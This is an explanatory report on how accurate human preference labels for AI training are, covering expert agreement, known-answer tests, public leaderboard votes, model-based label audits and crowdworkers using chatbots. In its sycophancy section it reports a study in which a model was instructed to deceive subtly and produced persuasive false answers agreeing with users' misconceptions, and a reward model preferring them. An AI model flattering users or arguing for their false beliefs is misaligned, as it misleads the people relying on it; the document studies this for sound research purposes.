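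*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used detailed scoring criteria and reference answers to build a set of legal preference pairs. In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, two people agreed 84% of the time with ties excluded and 79% with ties included. Agreement with ties included ranged from 65% on analyzing facts and evidence to 96% on drafting legal documents, though each figure must rest on few pairs. Even detailed criteria leave room for judgment. When two experts marked which criteria a response met on 101 professional tasks in *PRBench* (2025), their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.589.

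Agreement can be much lower in mental health. In a study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists rated responses on eight qualities after a 90-minute joint practice session. The study measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or noise. For a single psychiatrist's ratings, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. Some of the largest disagreements were over responses about suicide and self-harm.

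The psychiatrists would probably disagree about preference labels less often than those figures suggest. If one psychiatrist scores every response a point lower than another, their ratings differ, but they would still choose the same response from any pair. But the psychiatrist who gave almost every response a 2 would have had no basis for choosing between the two responses in most pairs on that quality.

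Larger panels can help when individual experts are inconsistent. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), between eight and ten counseling experts rated each simulated conversation. The intraclass correlation for one expert was 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five scales. A standard formula gives the reliability of the average of n experts when one expert has reliability ρ:

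nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For nine experts, that is about 0.69 to 0.76. The fifth scale had a single-expert figure of 0.03, and averaging nine experts would raise it to only 0.22. Averaging also doesn't settle disagreements about principle. Jafari and colleagues argue that their psychiatrists' average score can represent a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds.

Specialists can also notice things that generalists miss. Chi and colleagues studied model responses to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. Two annotators from a counseling program marked where a response endorsed the writer's interpretation of events, agreed with the writer's moral judgment of others, or amplified the writer's emotions. In 18 of the 30 instances that both annotators marked, a majority of the crowdworkers who rated the same response also detected the problem. With so few instances, the true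 detection rate could be from about 42% to 75%.

The crowdworkers missed many of these behaviors even though they had received descriptions of them. They also rated responses written in the style of a friend about as helpful as those in the style of a therapist, although the friend-style responses endorsed the writer's interpretation more often. Preference labels from similar people might therefore do little to discourage a model from agreeing too readily. But the specialists also found endorsement hard to judge. Their kappa was 0.40 for this group of behaviors, compared with 0.80 for soothing ones, and endorsement can be appropriate when someone really has been treated unfairly.

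### Who audits the expert?

An auditor needs to know the experts' accuracy to correct for their mistakes, but measuring it requires another reference standard. If a second panel supplies that standard, the auditor needs to know that panel's accuracy too, and so on.

Relabelling a sample can make it less clear whether the original labels are correct. For *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), expert panels scored diagnoses, and a second group of people rescored 30 of the cases. The second group matched the original panels less closely than a jury of language models did. The jury may have been more accurate than the second group, or it may have shared the original panels' mistakes. This comparison alone can't show which, because both were measured against the original panels' scores.

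An expert's judgment can be checked without another expert when it depends on something others can look up. For example, a physician who rejects a response because it gives ten times the recommended dose can cite the prescribing guide. The auditor then relies on the guide more than on the physician, and some audits use only items with factual answers. Such references don't help an auditor judge whether a blunt answer is better than a gentle one.

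In *Value Imprint* (2024), Obi, Pant and colleagues had five researchers classify 6,501 preferences from an Anthropic dataset by the human values each expressed. The researchers found some unethical responses that labelers had marked as preferred. After several rounds of discussion, they reached an alpha of 0.85 on 200 shared items. As with OpenAI's researchers in 2020, agreement after discussion can't show that the verdicts were right. But Obi and colleagues released their annotations and their definitions of each value, so readers can examine and challenge individual verdicts.

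Auditors can also report the experts' disagreements instead of resolving them all. Suppose two experts relabel 400 items, each with two options. They agree on 320, and the original labels match their choice on 280 of those. If the experts are right whenever they agree, the original labels are between 70% and 90% accurate, depending on how many are right on the 80 disputed items. A third expert could reduce this range to a single figure, but auditors should still report that the first two disagreed on one item in five.

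## Measured accuracy where one response is known to be right

Auditors can measure accuracy directly with pairs in which one response is known to be right and the other wrong. They ask people which response they prefer and count how often people choose the right one. If people choose it in 160 of 200 pairs, their accuracy on that kind of pair is 80%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

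Developers usually choose easy pairs for gold questions, but an auditor who wants to know how often people are wrong also needs hard ones.

Measured accuracy depends on how the auditor counts ties. Suppose people choose the right response in 70 of 100 pairs, choose the wrong one in 15, and call the other 15 ties. Their accuracy is 70% if ties count as misses and 82% if the auditor leaves them out.

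A labeler who chooses the response with the false statement may not have noticed it, or she may have noticed it and preferred that response anyway, perhaps because it was kinder or more complete. An auditor can tell these cases apart by also asking her which response is more accurate.

### Responses that agree with a mistaken user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used known-answer pairs to study *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. They collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from a benchmark of common falsehoods and a podcast about health fads. GPT-4 suggested the rest, and one of the researchers checked them.

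In each item, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. One response corrects the user and explains the error, and the other argues convincingly that the user is right. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, which gave 1,330 comparisons. The researchers asked only which response was better, and told the crowdworkers not to look anything up.

The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty. The easiest level included the claim that climate change is a hoax. The hardest included the claim that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational, which is false because the square root of 2 multiplied by itself is 2. Crowdworkers tended to prefer the truthful response, but less reliably as the difficulty rose.

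Sharma and colleagues graph the crowdworkers' accuracy by difficulty and by worker but don't state the percentages. They do state percentages for the reward model used to train Claude 2. It preferred the false response 95% of the time when the alternative was a bare denial such as "That seems wrong to me." When the alternative was a full explanation, it still preferred the false response for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

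Small differences in the graphs could easily be due to chance. Each level has about 33 misconceptions and 166 judgments. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error for one level is about 7 points if all the judgments are independent, and about 16 points if the five people judging a pair always agree. The margin for a single worker who judged 30 pairs would also be about 16 points.

Part of the fall in accuracy may come from mistakes in the answer key. Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by the probability that Claude 2 gave to each claim being true, so any true claim would probably have been in one of the harder levels. The hardest level includes claims that people could reasonably debate, such as that learning a foreign language improves critical thinking. The researchers acknowledge that some of the claims they labeled as misconceptions may be true, and recommend a larger, more thoroughly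 checked set for a definitive measurement.

The false responses were also unusually persuasive. The researchers instructed a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 drafts for each misconception, and used a reward model to pick the best. They describe this selection only for the false responses. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of how people would cope with a very capable model that flattered its users, but ordinary wrong answers are probably easier to reject.

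Because the crowdworkers were not allowed to look things up, the experiment measured how well people can judge from the text alone. Sharma and colleagues wanted to know this because they were interested in people supervising models on subjects outside their expertise. Labelers with a search engine could settle many of these claims in a minute, so the crowdworkers' error rate isn't an estimate of the error rate in a project that allows searching.

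But labelers often miss errors even when they are allowed to check facts, as did the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study and the Anthropic crowdworkers who preferred responses with dead links. To measure the effect of the ban, a study could give the same pairs to two randomly chosen groups and let only one search.

The crowdworkers in the experiment also didn't necessarily hold the beliefs in question, and the researchers expected this to make the workers' judgments more reliable. People judging answers to their own questions may do worse. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes someone who asked whether COVID vaccines are safe and considered the factually correct replies propaganda.

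### False answers among the preferred responses

Researchers can also check the preference labels that developers have already collected. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) checked the public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. They used GPT-4o to find the items about mathematics and drew 50 at random. Three annotators reviewed these and found that the preferred response contained an inaccurate answer in more than 40% of them.

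This doesn't mean that more than 40% of the labels were wrong. The annotators checked only the preferred response, and the rejected one may have been just as bad or worse. Góral and colleagues print three examples of flawed preferences:

- A user asks for the square root of 9. The preferred response is "Is that 3.16", and the rejected one is "3".
- A user asks for the value of z if 23z + 3 = 10. The preferred response gives 0.7 and the rejected one gives 2.6. The right answer is 7/23, or about 0.30.
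- A user asks for 27 + 10. Neither response gives a number, and in both versions the model replies that it is a smartphone and has no idea.

Only the first label is wrong when judged by factual accuracy. In the second example, the labeler chose the response closer to the right answer, and in the third there was no right answer to choose.

To find the labelers' accuracy, an auditor would need to check both responses and count only the pairs in which exactly one is right. Suppose the preferred response is false in 20 of the 50 items, and that 30 of the 50 pairs contain exactly one right response. The labelers' accuracy on those 30 pairs could still be almost anything:

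| Pairs where the labeler rejected the only right response | Pairs where the labeler chose the only right response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 100% |
| 5 | 25 | 83% |
| 15 | 15 | 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 33% |

The 40% is also imprecise because it comes from only 50 items, and its 95% interval is about 28% to 54%. It applies to mathematics questions answered by the weak models of the time, which often gave two wrong responses. It is still a useful warning for developers, because training on these labels would reward many false answers even if every labeler had picked the better response.

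Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain a label like the one for the square root of 9. In a separate test, Góral and colleagues gave 50 people sums such as 59 + 63 with two options. When one option was right, people answered an average of 26.5 out of 27 questions correctly (98%).

Three more sums were trick questions with two wrong options, and people could type their own answer instead. Some people chose a wrong option anyway, but it is unclear how many because the published figures contradict one another. The paper reports that 14 people recognized none of the trick questions and 15 missed exactly one. With those counts, the average number recognized can't be higher than 1.86 out of 3, but the paper gives it as 2.02.

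Developers can reduce this problem by not forcing annotators to choose one of the two responses. Góral and colleagues note that Meta let the annotators for its Llama 3.1 models provide their own answer when neither response was satisfactory. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators saw a reference answer and could mark both responses as bad. They had to judge correctness first and could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the responses were otherwise tied.

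### Code

Programmers can often establish which of two programs is right by running them. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, built three sets of known-answer pairs this way:

- 660 pairs in which one program passes thorough tests and the other fails;
- 352 pairs in which both programs are correct but one needs fewer processor instructions;
- 207 pairs in which a security analyzer finds a vulnerability in only one of the programs.

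Eighteen software developers judged the pairs, with three developers per pair and the majority deciding. The majority failed to pick the right program in 15.1% to 40.3% of the tasks, depending on the property judged, so it was right in about 60% to 85%. If the three developers' errors were independent, a single developer would have been right about 57% to 76% of the time, which is the more relevant range for datasets with one label per comparison.

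The developers worked carefully, spending an average of 7.8 minutes on each task. A majority verdict from three developers therefore took 23.4 minutes of paid work, and at that rate, judging all 1,219 pairs would take about 475 hours. No developer reported low confidence in any of the three sets, so discarding low-confidence labels would not have removed the mistakes.

The correctness pairs may have been easier to judge than they look, because people wrote all the correct programs and language models wrote all the wrong ones. A developer who recognized and preferred a human style of programming could have chosen correctly without finding the bug. Liu and colleagues removed the comments from the programs, which hides some of the difference in style. A stricter test would pair right and wrong programs written by the same model.

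Developers can also have good reasons to prefer a program that isn't the most correct one. *SWE-IF* (2025) tested 31 language models and found that a program's correctness and how well it followed other instructions predicted human preference much better together than either did alone. *WebCraftBench* (2026) compared an automated test of web applications with votes that six annotators had reviewed and corrected. The test agreed with 168 of 197 votes, and most disagreements were over applications with similar scores. When scores are similar, a mismatch between the test and the vote doesn't show that the voter was wrong.

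### Medicine

The evidence from medicine is less direct. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had a language model answer 150 patient questions that physicians had already answered on a website. Four physicians graded the model's answers, and the researchers classified 44% of those answers as low in accuracy. They then showed members of the public a mix of the physicians' answers from the website, the model's more accurate answers and its less accurate ones.

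People rated the model's low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and said they were likely to follow the advice even when it was potentially harmful. Length can't explain this, because the three kinds of answer didn't differ significantly in length, and the low-accuracy answers were the shortest on average. But people found the model's answers, accurate or not, easier to understand than the doctors'.

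People rated the medical answers one at a time, so the result doesn't show that they choose the right answer half the time. They might have noticed a mistake if they had seen an accurate answer to the same question beside it. A "low accuracy" answer isn't necessarily false, because an answer fell into that group if one physician graded it as accurate and the other three as "maybe". The physicians graded only the model's answers, so the study doesn't establish that the doctors' answers were all better.

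Outside medicine, *Bias in the Loop* (2025) measured how well people check single AI suggestions when the right answer is known. Participants reviewed an AI system's annotations on tables of emissions data. They were 66% accurate overall, and 68% accurate when they had to correct each annotation they marked as wrong. People who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. This suggests that labelers' attitudes to AI could affect their accuracy, although preference labelers choose between two responses instead of checking one.

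### Public votes

Visitors to public leaderboards ask whatever they like, so nobody has verified the right answer to most of their prompts. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built two test sets for *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. One contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena. The other contains 2,555 prompts from established tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions, with 32 responses to each prompt. A program can check whether each of these responses is correct.

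Athene-RM-70B, one of the best reward models tested on both sets, chose the response that the visitor had preferred in 67% of the votes, excluding ties. Given a right and a wrong response from the same language model, it chose the right one 69% of the time on average, ranging from 59% on difficult science questions to 79% on mathematics. A baseline based on length was right 46% of the time, and 31% on code, so a voter who favored longer programs would have done worse than chance.

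Frick and colleagues then trained nine copies of the same language model, each with a different reward model, and collected 12,190 votes on them from Chatbot Arena visitors. How well a reward model predicted votes was a better guide to how much visitors would like the trained model than how well it picked correct answers. For example, InternLM2-20B, the larger of two related reward models, was slightly better at picking correct answers (63% compared with 60%), but visitors clearly preferred the language model trained with the smaller one.

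The researchers say this is because correctness and human preference "do not necessarily align". The comparison supports this, but it was likely to favor the votes, because the researchers also used votes to decide which trained model was best. If they had judged the trained models by their number of correct answers, the correctness test might have been the better predictor. The study also doesn't measure how accurate visitors are, because nobody voted on the pairs with verified answers. Showing those pairs to visitors without telling them would be a good way to measure this.

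The harshest estimate comes from Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in the result because it sells human-labeled data and so competes with free votes. Surge AI says it analyzed 500 votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard (now called LMArena) and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its two examples, voters preferred a response claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. That vote was factually wrong, since the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

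Two examples don't establish a 52% error rate, though, and Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who judged them, whether the judges knew the original result, or how it counted ties. Visitors can vote for either response, a tie, or "both are bad", as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* describes. A strict judge who thought most responses were bad would disagree with most votes even if visitors had usually picked the better response. The experts in Chatbot Arena's own check agreed with 73% to 83% of the votes they reviewed, but the website's researchers have an interest in the result too.

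Surge AI also claims that visitors spend only two seconds skimming the responses. On *RSI Arena* (2026), a smaller public leaderboard, haste was a real problem, but most visitors took enough time to read. The organizers counted a vote only if the visitor had had time to read both responses, and they discarded all votes from browsers that mostly failed this check. In the first round, 1,291 of 1,685 votes (77%) passed, and in the second, 91% did. Of the 1,291 votes that passed, 10% were for "both are bad", so a forced choice would have produced many labels favoring responses that visitors considered unacceptable.

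Voters may do better when they can test the responses. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experienced programmers relabeled 470 comparisons from a website where visitors can run the code. They didn't know the models' names, had to run every program, and had up to ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with 80.4% of the original votes and the other with 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy against a known answer. In many of the disputed cases, both programs ran successfully but handled inputs or error messages differently.

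### Comparisons that nobody can check

Most preference labels aren't choices between a true response and a false one. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* checked 50 conversations from a preference dataset and found that most were about recommendations, emotions, politics or morals. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and 9 of those contained at least one error. In two cases the user had picked the response with the most mistakes. These are too few cases to give an error rate, and some of the mistakes were hard to catch, such as inexact statistics that reputable sources also repeat.

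Accuracy on the checkable items is a poor guide to accuracy on the whole dataset unless they make up most of it. Suppose a quarter of the items have a verifiable answer, and labelers are 80% accurate on those. If the other items also have right answers that nobody can verify, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 20% to 95%. If labelers do at least as well as chance on those other items, the range narrows to between 57.5% and 95%. For items that are purely a matter of taste, the factual error rate doesn't apply.

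Labelers are probably less accurate when a claim has a right answer but is hard to check. Auditors can verify a checkable claim, as can labelers with enough time, but neither can when the evidence is unavailable. The crowdworkers who couldn't look things up may therefore be a better guide to labelers' accuracy on hard-to-check claims than the labelers who could. Those crowdworkers were less accurate on misconceptions that were less obviously false, and they could be even less accurate on a dispute between two scientific explanations that even specialists haven't resolved. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment included only claims that the researchers thought they could classify as false.

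Developers could test labelers' accuracy with questions that nobody can answer yet. They might ask labelers to choose between two explanations of an unfinished experiment, or two predictions about next month's inflation rate, and score the labels once the result is known. The labelers couldn't look up the answer, and the auditor wouldn't have to rely on an expert's opinion. A single prediction can fail through bad luck, so developers would need many questions.

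## Using models to find wrong labels

Experts can recheck only a small part of a large dataset. The training part of Anthropic's public helpful-and-harmless dataset holds 160,800 comparisons, and at four minutes each, one expert would need more than 10,000 hours to review them. Developers therefore use models to choose which labels to check. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The developers train a reward model on the labels, or prompt a general language model to compare the responses.
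2. For each item, they calculate the probability that the model gives to the labeler's choice.
3. They flag the labels with the lowest probabilities.
4. A second judge, either a person or another model, decides whether each flagged label is wrong.
5. The developers drop the item, flip the label so that the other response becomes the preferred one, or pay for a new label.

A flagged label is worth checking but isn't necessarily wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, when two responses score two points apart, about 12 labels in 100 should favor the lower-scoring one.

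The second judge matters most when developers plan to flip labels. Flipping every flagged label makes the correct ones wrong, so it improves the dataset only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. Dropping the flagged labels raises accuracy as long as they are wrong more often than the rest, but it also discards the correct ones among them.

### An audit of the helpful-and-harmless test data

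In July 2026, researchers at Google published an audit of the test part of the helpful-and-harmless dataset, 8,552 comparisons that developers use to evaluate trained models. A wrong label there counts against any model that prefers the better response. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for labels that conflict with the labels of similar items:

1. For each item, a program found the 15 items with the most similar prompts.
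2. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, read the conversation and both responses. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to the labeler's choice.
3. They repeated this 15 times, each time first showing the model one of the similar items with its label as an example.
4. They averaged the change in the logarithm of the probability over the 15 examples, and compared the result with the same average for the similar items.
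5. They flagged the 450 items whose results were furthest from the median in either direction.

A very low result means that the labels of similar items made this label less likely. In the training data, the typical probability of such a label fell from about 17% to 4% once the model had seen an example. A very high result usually means that the model initially gave the label a probability of only about 3%, so almost any example raised it.

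In one flagged item, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether he can drive. The labeler preferred a response suggesting that he try driving to find out. The rejected response advised him not to drive if he felt drunk and offered to call him an Uber. In a similar item, a user wants help cheating his way out of a drunk-driving charge, and the labeler preferred a refusal.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as the second judge. It compared each of the 450 flagged items with the similar item that had most reduced the probability of the flagged label, and decided whether either label was wrong. It was instructed to ignore choices that could reasonably go either way. Gemini judged the flagged label wrong in 31.5% of cases, or about 141. It confirmed 191 errors in total, but some of these were in the similar items.

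Gemini also judged 18.4% of randomly chosen labels wrong, which is the closest figure to a base rate for this dataset. If that rate held for all 8,552 labels, Gemini would reject about 1,570, and only about 9% of those would be among the flagged items. Checking flagged items therefore turned up suspect labels at a higher rate than random checks did, but left most suspect labels unexamined.

The 18.4% is not an error rate, because Gemini can also reject correct labels. If it rejects a share s of the wrong labels, a share f of the right ones, and a share m of all labels, then:

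share of labels that are wrong = (m − f) / (s − f)

Suppose Gemini rejects 80% of wrong labels and 10% of right ones. Then about 12% of the random labels and about 31% of the flagged ones would be wrong. If it instead rejected 18.4% of right labels, the random sample might contain no errors.

Gemini's instructions also ranked harmlessness above helpfulness, whereas Anthropic had mostly let its crowdworkers decide what those words meant. A label that breaks Gemini's instructions may therefore have been a reasonable answer to the question the crowdworker was asked. But the advice to test-drive while drunk is hard to defend under either set of instructions.

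### What the other two judges found

Song and colleagues gave the same pairs of items to two more models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

| Models that judged the label wrong | Labels |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 191 |
| At least two of the three | 118 |
| All three | 38 |

The number of errors found depends on which model judges the labels. About 20 of the 118 labels were not among the 191 that Gemini rejected, so neither of the other models rejected roughly half of the labels that Gemini did.

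Song and colleagues attribute the differences between the models mainly to strictness, but strictness alone can't account for them. Gemini found an error in 38.4% of the pairs, Llama in 35.0%, and Claude in 25.2%. If the models differed only in how bad a label had to be before they rejected it, Llama would have rejected every label that Claude rejected, and Gemini every label that Llama rejected. All three would then have agreed on about 87% of the pairs. They agreed on 48%, compared with the roughly 33% expected from unrelated verdicts given at the same rates.

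Any two of the models agreed on 60% to 68% of the pairs. Corrected for chance, their agreement averaged only about 0.2. Models changing their own verdicts probably explains a small part of the disagreement, since Gemini repeated its verdict on 90 of 99 training pairs when the researchers asked again.

The 38 unanimous labels are the most promising ones for a person to recheck. If the models' verdicts were unrelated, only about 15 pairs would have been unanimous. But no expert relabelled these items, so the counts of 191, 118 and 38 reflect only the models' opinions.

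The researchers used the same method on the training data, where Gemini classified 2,750 of the 8,485 flagged labels as wrong. If these classifications are correct, flipping every flagged label would have corrected those 2,750 but made the other 5,735 wrong.

### Flipping labels without a second judge

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) flipped a much larger share of the labels and relied on a single reward model. They wanted cleaner data to test a way of directing human labelers to the items that a language model is most likely to get wrong. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped every label for which it scored the rejected response higher. This changed 25% of the labels in the helpful-and-harmless dataset (roughly 40,000) and 20% of those in OpenAI's dataset of Reddit summaries (roughly 19,000).

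To check whether this had helped, the researchers trained a small language model on each version with DPO. They then measured how often its responses beat those of the same model before DPO.

| Dataset | Win rate with original labels | Win rate with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-and-harmless | 51.0% | 55.7% |
| Reddit summaries | 59.4% | 60.2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged which output won on 4,000 test items per dataset. If the two win rates in each row are independent, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 2 points. The 4.7-point gain on the helpful-and-harmless data is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of test items, but the 0.8-point gain on the summaries could be.

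Xu and colleagues take the higher win rates as a sign that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. The win rates could also have risen because flipping made the labels more uniform or moved them closer to Claude's preferences. In the earlier example where people split 83 to 17 on every pair, a reward model that had learned the majority's preference would flip 17% of the labels, although nobody had made a mistake. A flip rate of 20% is therefore not evidence that 20% of the labels were wrong.

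The researchers then used the flipped labels as ground truth for all their experiments. When their method called for a human label, they supplied the label left after the reward model's corrections. They report that the method matched full human labeling with 6% to 7% of the human effort, but in this test a mistake the reward model had learned from the labelers would count as correct.

Xu and colleagues took the idea of flipping from Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who used several reward models in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. With K reward models, the strength of a label is the average gap between the scores of the two responses:

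strength = [(r₁(chosen) − r₁(rejected)) + … + (r_K(chosen) − r_K(rejected))] / K

A strongly negative average means the models consistently favor the rejected response. An average near zero suggests the responses are similar or the models disagree. Using several models reduces the effect of chance variation in training any one of them, but it doesn't remove the effect of mistakes in the labels they all learned from.

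### Checking the labeler's reasons

Researchers can also use a model to look for problems without having it choose the better response. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected judgments about messages that AI agents wrote on a user's behalf. Labelers compared two messages, marked whether each leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant, and explained their choice in at least 12 words.

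A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, then rated how specific each explanation was and checked whether it matched the labeler's choice and the facts of the scenario. The researchers reviewed the labelers whose explanations the model often flagged, and removed all work by those they confirmed were doing poor work. The labeling software also warned labelers about likely contradictions, such as preferring the only message they had marked as a leak.

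If a labeler writes that message A reveals a patient's diagnosis and message B doesn't, but chooses A as the more private message, a model can detect the contradiction without taking a position on privacy. The check therefore depends less on the model's own preferences. But it won't catch a mistaken view that the labeler explains consistently. If she believes that a client has already agreed to share his bank balance, and nothing in the scenario contradicts her, her explanation will match her choice.

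### When a model matches the average better than people do

Developers might trust a model's verdicts more if the model agrees with people more than people agree with one another. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case. It tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, for instance by correcting misinformation or leaving important decisions to the user. For part of the study, 468 crowdworkers scored 900 responses, with about five people scoring each one.

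OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the average human score at an alpha of 0.583, while an individual crowdworker agreed with the average of the others at 0.320. Sturgeon and colleagues read cases where o3 and the crowdworkers disagreed, and tended to side with o3.

This doesn't prove that o3's scores were right. A model can match the average better than a typical person just by being more consistent, as Anthropic's 2022 reward model may have done, even if it shares the crowd's mistakes. If 80% of people prefer a false response in every pair, a model that always prefers it is wrong on every item, while people are right 20% of the time on average. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that crowdworkers don't provide ground truth for this task.

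The comparison in *PrivacyAlign* is less favorable to models. Tamber and colleagues carefully labeled 60 messages themselves. Four recent language models agreed with their verdicts on leaks with an average kappa of 0.45, while the majority vote of the human labelers reached 0.62. When the models were given people's comments on the other message in each pair, their average rose to 0.54. The models apparently lacked some of the labelers' knowledge of what people consider private, although 60 messages are too few for a precise comparison.

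### The circularity objection

The main objection to this kind of audit is that it uses the product of human labels to check human labels. It can be set out as follows:

1. A reward model learns what a good response is from preference labels, and general language models have usually also had training based on human judgments.
2. If many labelers make the same mistake, the model can learn the mistake as part of what makes a response good.
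3. The model will then give a high probability to wrong labels that contain the mistake, and a low probability to right labels from people who avoided it.
4. A second model with similar training may confirm those verdicts.
5. A model's disagreement with a label is therefore not enough to show that the label is wrong.

How serious this is depends on the second premise. A model trained on many labels can detect random mistakes because they differ from the usual answer. But if most labelers make the same mistake, the usual answer is wrong, and the model will flag the correct labels instead.

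The earlier example with 800 ordinary items and 200 misleading ones shows both effects. Suppose a reward model learns the majority's answer to every item. It flags the 40 wrong labels among the ordinary items and the 40 right ones among the misleading items. If the developer flips all 80, the labels on the ordinary items are all correct and those on the misleading items are all wrong. Every label now agrees with the model, but overall accuracy is still 80%.

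In the audit by Song and colleagues, three language models disagreed with 35% to 39% of all the human labels in the test data. That is about twice the share of randomly chosen labels that Gemini judged wrong, so at least one of these ways of counting errors is very inaccurate. The models also disagreed with 53% to 61% of the flagged labels that Gemini had accepted, and with 73% to 83% of the labels it had rejected. The models and Gemini therefore tend to reject the same labels, but this could be because they recognize the same errors or, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, because they share the same biases.

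A model can gain an unfair advantage when it is tested against its own labels. Tamber and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to decide which facts about imaginary users should stay private, then tested several models against those decisions. GPT-5.5 had the lowest violation rate, at 2.6%, but the researchers warn that the test should favor the model that wrote the labels.

### Ways to make the check more independent

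Using several models helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each wrongly reject 10% of correct labels. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject only one correct label in 1,000. If they always make the same mistakes, all three will reject one in 10, the same as a single model. Models from different companies are probably more independent than several reward models trained on one dataset, but they still learn from much of the same public text.

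Tools can settle some factual disputes without relying on a model's opinion. In another dataset, Song and colleagues found a response with a perfect helpfulness score that listed dates in 2024 as Thursdays, though none of them were. A calendar program could confirm these errors immediately. Another highly rated response cited papers that the researchers couldn't verify, which an auditor could look for in a library catalog. Auditors can also run code and open links. But these tools can't show whether a response is too blunt, or how much a factual error should count against an otherwise better answer.

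People can also review a random sample of the labels, as long as it includes both flagged and unflagged ones and the reviewers don't know which are which. Suppose experts check 200 of the 450 flagged labels in the helpful-and-harmless test data and 200 of the 8,102 others. They find that 40% of the flagged labels and 10% of the others are wrong. The estimate is then:

0.40 × 450 + 0.10 × 8,102 ≈ 990 wrong labels

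About 180 of these would be among the flagged labels and 810 among the rest, so the model would have found only 18% of the errors. The estimate for the unflagged labels is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 470 to 1,150. To improve it, a developer would need experts to spend most of their time on unflagged labels. Reviewing only the flagged labels would take less time, but it would miss the other 810 errors.

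## Crowdworkers who hand the task to a language model

The audits described so far compare a model's judgment with a person's, which serves no purpose if the person got her answer from a model. Crowdworkers usually earn more by finishing more tasks, and a chatbot can do many of them in seconds. A labeler can paste a prompt and two responses into a chatbot and submit its choice as her own, and the dataset will record it as a human preference.

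### Summaries on Mechanical Turk

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure how often crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used language models. They had workers summarize the abstracts of medical research papers, a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. Horta Ribeiro and West had used the same task in a 2019 study of how information gets lost when people summarize, and machine-written summaries would have defeated that study's purpose.

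Workers received $1 to summarize an abstract in about 100 words, a task the researchers expected to take four minutes. Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers submitted 48 summaries. The researchers removed two duplicates, leaving 46. Code on the page recorded each worker's keystrokes and any copying and pasting.

A commercial detector, GPTZero, recognized only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT, so they built their own:

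1. They collected human-written text from the 2019 study, consisting of the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries.
2. They gave ChatGPT the instructions that the workers saw and had it write 20 summaries of each abstract, or 320 in total.
3. They trained a small language model to tell the two kinds of text apart. It classified 99% of the test summaries correctly, and 97% when the test used only abstracts that it had not seen in training.
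4. They ran it on the 46 new summaries.

The classifier gave 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) a probability above 50% of being synthetic, and 15 (33%) a probability above 98%. The published estimate of 33–46% therefore reflects the choice of cutoff and doesn't include the uncertainty from a small sample. The 95% interval is 31% to 61% with the lower cutoff and 20% to 45% with the higher one.

The classifier didn't use the keystroke logs, so the researchers could check its labels against them. Workers had typed five of the summaries entirely in the text box, and the classifier labeled all five as human at the higher cutoff. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, it labeled ten as synthetic, which suggests that workers had pasted those from a chatbot. Pasting alone is weak evidence of chatbot use, because workers pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries,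 and many had copied phrases from the abstract.

Five typed summaries are a very small test, though, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 30% of human-written summaries would still get all five right about 17% of the time.

The study also covered only written summaries, not choices between two responses, so 33–46% is not an estimate of how many preference labels come from models. Veselovsky and colleagues speculate that the problem could affect any writing task whose instructions work as a prompt for a chatbot. Workers could give a comparison task to a chatbot just as easily, but they have less reason to, because they can avoid the work by clicking at random. Using a model becomes more attractive when gold questions catch people who do this, because a model will get most easy questions right.

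### Asking people not to use models

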